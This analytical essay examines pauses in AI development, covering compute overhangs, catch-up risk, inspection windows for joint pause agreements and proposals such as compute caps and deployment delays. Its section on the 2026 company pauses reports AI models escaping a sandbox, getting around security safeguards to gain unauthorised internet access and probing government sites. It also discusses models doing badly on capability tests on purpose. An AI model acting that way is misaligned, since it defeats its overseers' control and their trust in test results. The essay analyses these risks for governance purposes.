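| Unused telecoms fibre after 2001 | Investment bust | Fibre stays useful much longer than chips |
| New generations of optical fibre and particle accelerators | Data shortage | New designs needed new equipment, while a new AI method could run on existing chips |
| Chess programs | Compute freeze | Programmers had ever faster computers for their research |
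| Neural networks in 2012 | Data shortage | Gamers, not AI companies, paid for the chips |

The clearest bursts, jet cars in 1964 and neural networks in 2012, both used ready-made hardware that a separate market had funded for years. Airlines had bought jet engines, and gamers had bought graphics cards. AI chips have no outside market of that size today, because AI companies and their customers are the main users. During a training halt, however, customers of existing models could pay for the chips.

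## How much warning would each stall leave?

A stall usually delays dangerous AI, but fast catch-up afterward can also leave people less time to react once signs of danger appear. Gan models a lab that pauses while its compute keeps growing. If the first clear signs of danger appear halfway up the capability range and the danger itself arrives at the top, a 12-month pause at the start delays the danger by 5.2 months but cuts the warning time from 2.9 months to 2.1. A five-year pause delays the danger by 43 months and leaves about a week of warning.

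A pause that begins after the signs appear lengthens the warning instead. If the lab stops for 12 months at the halfway point, the warning time rises from 2.9 months to 13.5 months, because it includes the pause.

### What people can learn during a stall

People may also recognise danger earlier if they have had time to study weaker systems. Suppose studying existing models during the early 12-month pause lets them spot the signs at 0.3 on Gan's capability scale instead of 0.5. They then have 4.1 months of warning after the restart, more than the 2.9 months they would have had without a pause. After a five-year pause, spotting the signs at 0.3 gives them about 13 days instead of seven. The lab then covers the whole range in a month, so earlier recognition can't add much warning unless the signs are already visible in the old models.

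How much people learn depends on the kind of stall. In a training halt, the existing models stay in use, and customers and researchers will find many of their faults over the years. But a model too weak to deceive its testers gives them little practice at catching one that can. During a compute freeze or a data shortage, labs can keep releasing somewhat better models, and each release may expose a new problem. In an investment bust, the old models keep running, but fewer people are paid to study them.

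### Risk while waiting and risk per step

Warning time doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Gan estimates this separately, taking the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The calculation uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in the world for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each unit of capability gained, since nobody fully knows the properties of a stronger model before training it. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, converts it to a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

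The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's scenario, H is 1.386 at full speed, which gives a probability of 75%.

If safety knowledge never grows, a lab that moves slowly faces more of the first danger, because it spends more months at each level, but the same amount of the second, because it takes the same steps. A pause followed by catch-up adds months at one level and shortens the time spent at every later one.

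A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model's hazard is 0.00235 a month. The lab then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 70.3%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability instead. By Gan's formulas, the model the lab holds on to at that point is more than nine times as dangerous per month as the first one.

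These inputs are assumptions. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose to divide the full-speed danger equally between time and steps. Gan finds that the same pause lowers the probability by only 2.3 points if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. With a full-speed probability of 25%, the formulas give a reduction of 2.7 points. The reduction would be zero if all the danger came from steps, and about 10 points if it all came from time.

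The calculation also gives no value to warning time. It assumes that safety knowledge doesn't grow, so nobody can make use of a warning, and getting through the dangerous levels quickly can only help.

In Gan's main scenario, safety research does work, and a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If a lab pauses for a year near the start, moves its capability researchers' compute to safety and then catches up, the probability of catastrophe is 20%. If it instead returns to its old pace after the pause and uses the extra chips to serve customers, the probability is 15%. Catching up therefore adds about five points, probably because it leaves safety researchers fewer months to work while capability rises. That is small compared with the 55 points by which the first pause lowers the probability, but this comparison depends entirely on safety research being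 as productive as Gan assumes.

### If faster steps are more dangerous

Gan assumes that a step carries the same risk however quickly a lab takes it, and acknowledges that catch-up could add risk if this is wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the general condition. Their paper is about technology as a whole, and it lets the hazard from new technology rise in proportion to

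(speed of progress)^ζ

Doubling the speed halves the time each step takes, so it multiplies the risk per step by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ = 1, speed doesn't change the risk per step, just as playing Russian roulette faster doesn't change the risk of each turn. Going faster makes each step safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1.

The table applies this exponent to the step risk in Gan's scenario, still with no growth in safety knowledge. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

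| Exponent ζ | Risk of a step taken at twice the speed | Probability after a 12-month pause | Probability after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 70% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times as high | 74% | 94% |
| 2 | Twice as high | 78% | Over 99% |

For the one-year pause, the benefit disappears at an exponent of about 1.6. The five-year pause is far more sensitive to the exponent, because the lab then moves between 12 and 32 times as fast as it would have without a pause. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, so we don't know whether a long pause in which compute keeps growing would help or hurt.

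Several new systems arriving together could interact in ways that nobody has time to test, or could overwhelm the few people able to examine them. But one safety measure can sometimes cover many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many risky biological experiments are under way. Every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, however, so that cost rises with the number of laboratories.

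In their model, a government that always makes the best trade-off between safety and consumption would respond to faster progress with stricter rules, so acceleration could lower risk even with an exponent somewhat above 1. They warn that poor policy could reduce or reverse this effect. If a pause agreement suddenly collapsed, governments would probably make policy in a hurry and under pressure from rivals.

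Their argument against standing still is more robust. If the world stops at a level of technology that carries any monthly risk of catastrophe, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. They add, in a passage that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. This does not rule out a temporary stall, but the risk during the stall has to be included in the calculation.

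### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the best time to wait is near the end of development. Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

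Until that system exists, safety researchers have to guess which of its features will matter. Once it exists, they can test the real thing under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom divides the time after that into four phases:

- a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress
- about a year of fast progress
- several years at roughly the rate before AGI
- very slow progress from then on

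With this pattern, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. An early stall uses up waiting time when research is less productive. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later.

Testing can make the late pause more useful. In Bostrom's model, a system's probability of failing a test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 95% risk therefore passes 5% of tests, one with a 20% risk passes 80%, and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. Such tests are good at revealing a very dangerous system but poor at distinguishing a fairly risky one from a safer one. They help only if developers are willing to keep waiting after a bad result.

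In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average, and with it Bostrom assumes they might live about 1,400 years. Ignoring everything else, launching at once would lengthen their expected lives as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. In the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says the paper doesn't address which timing would minimise existential risk. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

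The claim about when safety research works best doesn't depend on Bostrom's ethics, and Gan tests a version of it. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause for safety research works best at the very start if early knowledge keeps its full value, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. A later start is clearly better only if research becomes more productive and half of the early knowledge also goes out of date as models change. Even then, the advantage is small. Pausing at month 9.2, the best time to start, leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the very start.

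Gan's lab returns to its old pace after these pauses. If it instead used all its new chips to catch up, a late pause would leave the least time for the final and most dangerous part of the range. Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could do harm, along with the lost chance for society to get used to weaker systems. One reader replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, which would leave no overhang. That is true if the pause stops both, but most proposals that governments might accept would let at least one continue.

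### The response window in a joint pause

When two countries pause together, each also needs enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how this response window changes during the pause.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up ideas from the leader, which close about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from those ideas as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

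If both countries stop, the gap between their best models stays the same, but their compute doubles every six months. If the follower breaks the agreement two years later, it has 16 times as much compute, and its own research goes four times as fast at any given level of capability. But it doesn't absorb the leader's ideas any faster, so the time it needs falls by about half, not three quarters.

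| Month in which the follower secretly resumes | Time to reach the leader's frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader must detect the breach and restart its own programme within this time to stay ahead. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models would be the same.

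A shorter window also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheater is less likely to be caught in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but if it is, both countries race and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

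If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the window lasts w months, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

To keep this chance at 32%, m must double whenever w halves. At the start, inspections can take 31 months on average to find a violation. After two years, they must find one in 15 months on average. Each country pays for the inspections, and in Gan's example the cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating once the window drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9.

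Cheaper monitoring lets the countries afford more of it, so they can tolerate a shorter window. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when a breach could no longer succeed before the planned end of the three-year pause. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. Slow responses also shorten the agreement, which can last only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months.

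If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. If chips accumulate faster, with compute doubling every three months, it can last only until month 10.9.

Evenly matched rivals have less time. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so there would be no agreement at the original monitoring cost, though there could be one at half that cost. If the countries are also equal in capability, either would take the lead as soon as it cheated, and the window would depend on how large a lead would be decisive.

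An agreement that deters cheating may still give poor warning of it. In Gan's example, at the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breach, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. Catching 90% of breaches in time would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for.

The dates in this model are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence for them. Gan also treats losing the lead as decisive. If the follower broke a three-year pause on its first day and the leader waited, the follower would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would still reach the top of the capability range first after restarting as planned. The breach matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use its better AI in a military crisis.

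The direction of the result is easier to believe than the dates. Whatever the payoffs, a secret programme with more chips needs less time, so the window shrinks as compute grows. If compute stopped growing too, the window would no longer shrink for this reason. The window could also be much shorter than Gan's if AIs were doing most of the research, as in Davidson's two-week explosion.

### How the end of each stall would look

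Outsiders have the most time to react if they can see a stall ending before anyone has stronger models. The number of actors who can resume scaling also matters, because two governments are easier to persuade or restrain than dozens of labs. The table compares the stalls on both points and on how quickly the new resources could turn into capability.

| Stall | Signs that it is ending | Who could resume | Time to much stronger models |
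|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt that governments lift | Public negotiations and a date | Every lab that kept enough chips | Weeks to months |
| Training halt that someone breaks secretly | Possibly none, unless inspectors or spies find out | A government or lab with large data centres | Weeks to months |
| Compute freeze | Chip orders, building sites and new power connections | Companies and governments that can get new chips | Usually one to five years |
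| Investment bust | Rising chip rents, new loans and purchases of bankrupt sites | A few rich buyers at the frontier, but many users of existing models | Months for a pooled run, then years for new chips |
| Data shortage | Possibly none until someone publishes or uses a new method | Any lab with spare chips that learns the method | Probably several months |

A compute freeze gives the clearest physical signs. Large data centres take years to build and need a huge supply of electricity, so a company can hardly hide one. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and their orders would show who was preparing to expand. An existing chip stockpile is the exception, because its owners could switch it on much sooner. A software-only intelligence explosion would give no such signs either, because it would happen inside data centres already running.

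In an investment bust, market prices provide evidence every day, but it is hard to interpret. Rents for different chips moved in opposite directions in 2026, and a rise could mean that customers want more of the existing models or that someone is gathering chips for a very large training run. Buying many bankrupt data centres would be easier to notice, since it involves creditors, courts and often regulators. The spread of existing models to new users would be harder to follow, because thousands of groups could each rent cheap chips without attracting attention.

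A lawful end to a training halt might give months of notice before the first new training run, while a secret breach would give none. Competitors would also see a lawful end coming, and could prepare their data, code and chips to start on the first permitted day. That preparation would shorten the time between the restart and the first much stronger model, although governments would at least know which labs to watch.

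A data shortage could end with even less outside evidence, because no treaty would require anyone to declare a discovery. A lab that found a much better method could test it on a small scale without building or buying anything. The first visible sign might be higher prices or slower service when the lab moved chips from customers to a large training run. Labs also do this for ordinary training runs, so outsiders could easily miss the difference.

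If a university group published the discovery, everyone would get the same warning, but labs with spare chips could begin using the discovery immediately.

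## Can a stall be ended without a jump?

According to AI Impacts, progress jumps after a stall only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if labs can then recover much of the progress they missed. These conditions suggest that a jump could be reduced by letting less overhang build up during the stall or by releasing it gradually, though neither remedy works completely. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that almost every proposal for slowing AI leaves some overhang, and that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained beforehand.

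### Restricting chips, training and research together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most sweeping limits. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Some existing models already exceed the ban's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

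The agreement would also prohibit research aimed at more capable general AI, because limits on chips become weaker as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could get the same result in about eight weeks. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, and eventually home computers.

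The agreement keeps the stock of unused algorithms small but does less to limit the stock of chips. Factories could keep making them as long as inspectors tracked each one and checked what it was doing. A government that openly broke the agreement could start using a large number of chips at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and write that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring instead because it lets people keep using today's AI and is more politically acceptable. An agreement that also capped chip production would leave a smaller overhang.

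The drawbacks are serious even without such a cap. People would forgo the benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments would also gain powers over computing and research that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because so few people have the necessary skills (thousands or tens of thousands) that interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a lot.

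The agreement could still end badly if a leader who suspected a secret project elsewhere abandoned the agreement and started racing, with all the monitored chips available. Scher and colleagues suggest a slower, planned ending, in which development resumes only after alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, and then through a single project under global monitoring. That would avoid a race on the first day, though they leave the details open.

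### Advancing software on a fixed stock of chips

In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests an alternative that reverses Plan A's approach. It would ban the construction of data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, a defector would have only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

Davidson's main argument is that starting with software is easier to undo. Governments that start with software and find the resulting models too hard to understand can allow more chips later, although building would take years. Governments that start with hardware and find that they can't police it would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which their owners would resist. Davidson expects people to learn much more about both approaches, so he would begin with the one that leaves more options open.

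The argument is strong for chips but weaker for algorithms, because governments could in principle switch off a data centre but couldn't recall an algorithm. If ten years of software-first development produced an algorithm that made dangerous AI cheap, people could keep using it. Davidson's plan therefore preserves the option of restricting hardware but gradually removes the option of restricting algorithms.

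Davidson recognises that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and proposes three defences. Companies could improve their security. They could favour algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute, which a small secret project wouldn't have. They could also design software and chips for each other, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. None of these would do much against a government that used its own large data centres to break the agreement.

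Holding chips fixed also doesn't ensure that software advances slowly. Researchers might find better methods faster than the rules allowed companies to use them, and the unused methods would pile up. AI systems that do research could make this happen very quickly. Software-first development would need its own enforced limit on capability or research.

### Raising a limit in steps

After a training halt, governments could let labs use the accumulated compute gradually. Suppose that after a three-year halt, labs have enough chips for a training run 125 times as large as the limit allows. The chip stock keeps growing fivefold a year, and governments raise the limit by a fixed factor each year.

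| Yearly rise in the limit | Growth in training compute, compared with before the halt | Time until labs use up the overhang |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | As fast | Never |
| 10-fold | 1.4 times as fast | 7 years |
| 25-fold | Twice as fast | 3 years |
| 125-fold | 3 times as fast | 1.5 years |

The middle column compares rates on a logarithmic scale. A 25-fold yearly rise could be split into monthly steps of about 31%, so no single step has to be large. But at any comfortable pace the overhang lasts for years, and during that time a breach or a change of government could release what remains of it at once. If growth in the chip stock slowed to twofold a year, labs could use up the whole overhang in a little over five years without exceeding their old pace. Stepped limits therefore work much better when combined with some restraint on chip production.

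A limit that governments can adjust also helps when nobody knows which period will be the most dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or adjustable taxes, instead of a complete pause. A complete pause might come too early, and if it were lifted before the dangerous period, people could have no more time during that period than they would have had without a pause, or even less. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments measure capability regularly and tighten or loosen their limits accordingly. Companies might then make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities.

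The overhang that builds up under a limit depends on what the limit measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies under such a limit could keep discovering better pretraining algorithms but couldn't use them to their full effect. Once the limit was loosened, a company might very quickly return to near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on those algorithms too.

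Perplexity can also be manipulated. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

Competition may be the biggest threat to a gradual release of an overhang. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It suggests that the United States could slow down alone and speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That is a sensible way to limit the risk of falling behind, but it allows for the kind of sudden reversal that turns an overhang into a jump.

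There may be less need to hurry than these figures suggest. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's and wouldn't be lost in a few months of slower research. If the government accepted this, it could keep raising its limit in steps even as Chinese models caught up.

### Putting the spare compute to other uses

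Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would change how AI companies use their chips without limiting chip production. From January 2027, each company could use no more than 15% of its compute for capability research, which includes experiments, training stronger models and running AIs that help with either. Companies would use the rest to serve customers, monitor for misuse or support safety research.

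A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, which uses a slightly looser cap, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company with 100 chips cuts the share it uses for capability research from 64% to 15%, it goes from 64 research chips to 15. If its total stock grows fivefold a year, the 15% share reaches 64 chips after about 11 months. Its research compute then stays about 11 months behind where it would have been, however long the cap lasts. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments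 to use the time to agree on something more durable.

How much the cap slows research depends on whether people or AIs do the work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If people do all the research, cutting compute from 64 chips to 15 slows progress to about 52% of its previous speed. If AIs running on the same chips do it all, labour falls in proportion to compute, and progress slows to 23%. The cap would therefore slow research most when AIs had taken it over, which is also when an explosion is most likely.

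When the cap ends, a company can switch its chips back to research, and Larsen and colleagues accept that this could cause a spike in progress. A company that went from using 15% of its chips for research back to 64% would immediately have 4.3 times as much research compute. Its research would go about twice as fast with Gan's exponent of 0.5, and nearly three times as fast with Davidson's 0.7. Unlike the step after a complete training halt, which gets larger with each year of the halt, this step is the same size whether the cap has lasted one year or five, because capped and normal research compute both grow in proportion to the company's stock of chips.

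More compute for customers could also bring in more revenue, which would pay for more chips. The policy might then increase the number of chips a company could later switch to research. The AI Futures Project mentions one remedy, modifying chips so that they can only run existing models. Reversing the modification would take time, and inspectors might notice.

Some other uses could help capability research indirectly. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Even if a company had to use all its compute for customers, it could save training data generated before the rule began, and its staff could keep making models more efficient to run. The company could then use the data and the new methods when the rule ended.

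Auditors would also make mistakes. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

Safety research is the most useful way to use the spare chips, but it is hard to tell apart from capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that any secret capability work would also help their competitors. The required share would start small, at around 5%, and rise to perhaps 25% if the rule worked. But companies might then keep their best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant.

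Companies could also give safety research more compute without slowing capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. If it comes from customers, stronger models arrive on the same dates, so there is no stall and no overhang. In Gan's main example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result assumes a limit on how much service customers can lose and, as in Gan's other models, that safety research is productive. Taking compute from customers also doesn't help people who need more time for other reasons, such as preparing for job losses.

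IFP, an American think tank, proposes a milder version that sets thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and moves compute and staff towards using existing AI only after a company passes one. This avoids diverting them before it is necessary, but it depends on detecting in time that a company has passed a threshold.

### Waiting periods for new models

During a waiting period, a lab can keep training stronger models but must use older ones for its research. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two lengths of wait.

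| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress and, in the longer case, to every small improvement from January 2027. The delay to the later milestone is longer than the wait because slower research delays each new model, which slows work on the next.

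Finished models that nobody is allowed to use for research yet build up under the rule. If the rule ended, a lab could start using its newest model that day, but it would gain at most the last 14 or 90 days of progress. Keeping the rule for years wouldn't lengthen that period.

The same wait slows progress more when progress is faster. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 60-day-old model has about two-thirds of the newest model's time horizon. If they doubled every month, it would have only a quarter. If someone broke the rule, the jump would be as large as this gap, so a long wait during very fast progress could still leave a sizeable overhang.

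elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap on research compute is about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. The cap slows progress immediately, while the wait has more of its effect later. Ignoring politics, they would use both.

The details of a delay rule determine what a lab can save up while it waits. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, then test that version for the required time before staff could use it for anything else. Training could continue during testing. If the rule also blocked training of the next version, annawang argues, better algorithms would accumulate, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer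 versions for testing.

A company could still break the rule by using a new model on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, requires audited records of all the company's compute. Auditors would also have to judge which uses of a model count as capability research. Exceptions for safety research would make that judgment harder, but without them safety researchers would also have to wait for the new models.

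### The company pauses of 2026

Several AI companies stopped part of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. Fortune (2026) reports a pause at Anthropic too, and that some people in the industry credited both pauses to an open letter about slowing AI.

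OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI set a condition for restarting instead of a date, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

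OpenAI used some of the time to change its rules. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On the same day it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

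Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers inside it). No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

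Lifland reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, about 6% of six weeks. It is as if 94% of the progress expected in those six weeks could happen without the new pretraining run.

That is plausible because pretraining is only one step in developing AI, and the other steps can continue without it for a while. Researchers can improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, test new algorithms, and use the chips reserved for the pretraining run for other experiments. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning and similar methods could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

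The postponed run could also produce a stronger model than the lab would have trained in November. At the growth rates used earlier, in six weeks the number of chips grows by about 20% and algorithms become about 13% more efficient, which together raise effective compute by about 37%.

If a lab stopped all its capability research, it would lose the experiments and the new algorithms as well, so the delay would be longer. Stopping a single step could also cause a long delay if every other step soon depended on it. Pretraining might become such a step if the delay lasted a year or two and researchers ran out of ways to improve the old models.

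The 2026 pauses show that a large AI company can stop frontier training at short notice, use the time to write new safety rules, and start again. They give almost no evidence about the size of an overhang after several years. OpenAI's September halt was short, and even in two weeks a stock growing fivefold a year increases by only about 6%. Any catch-up would be too small to see in the published measures of AI progress. Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December.

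Both companies also kept their staff and customers, and investors could expect training to resume soon. During a halt of several years, investors might stop buying chips and research teams might break up. Each company could also choose when to restart, without trusting a foreign government or fearing that an agreement was about to collapse.

OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear. If it stopped for two weeks every three months, it would lose about eight weeks of training a year, but it would restart each time with only about 6% more chips than when it stopped. Frequent short pauses could therefore slow a lab down without producing one large jump, provided each pause covered most of its research and not just one step.
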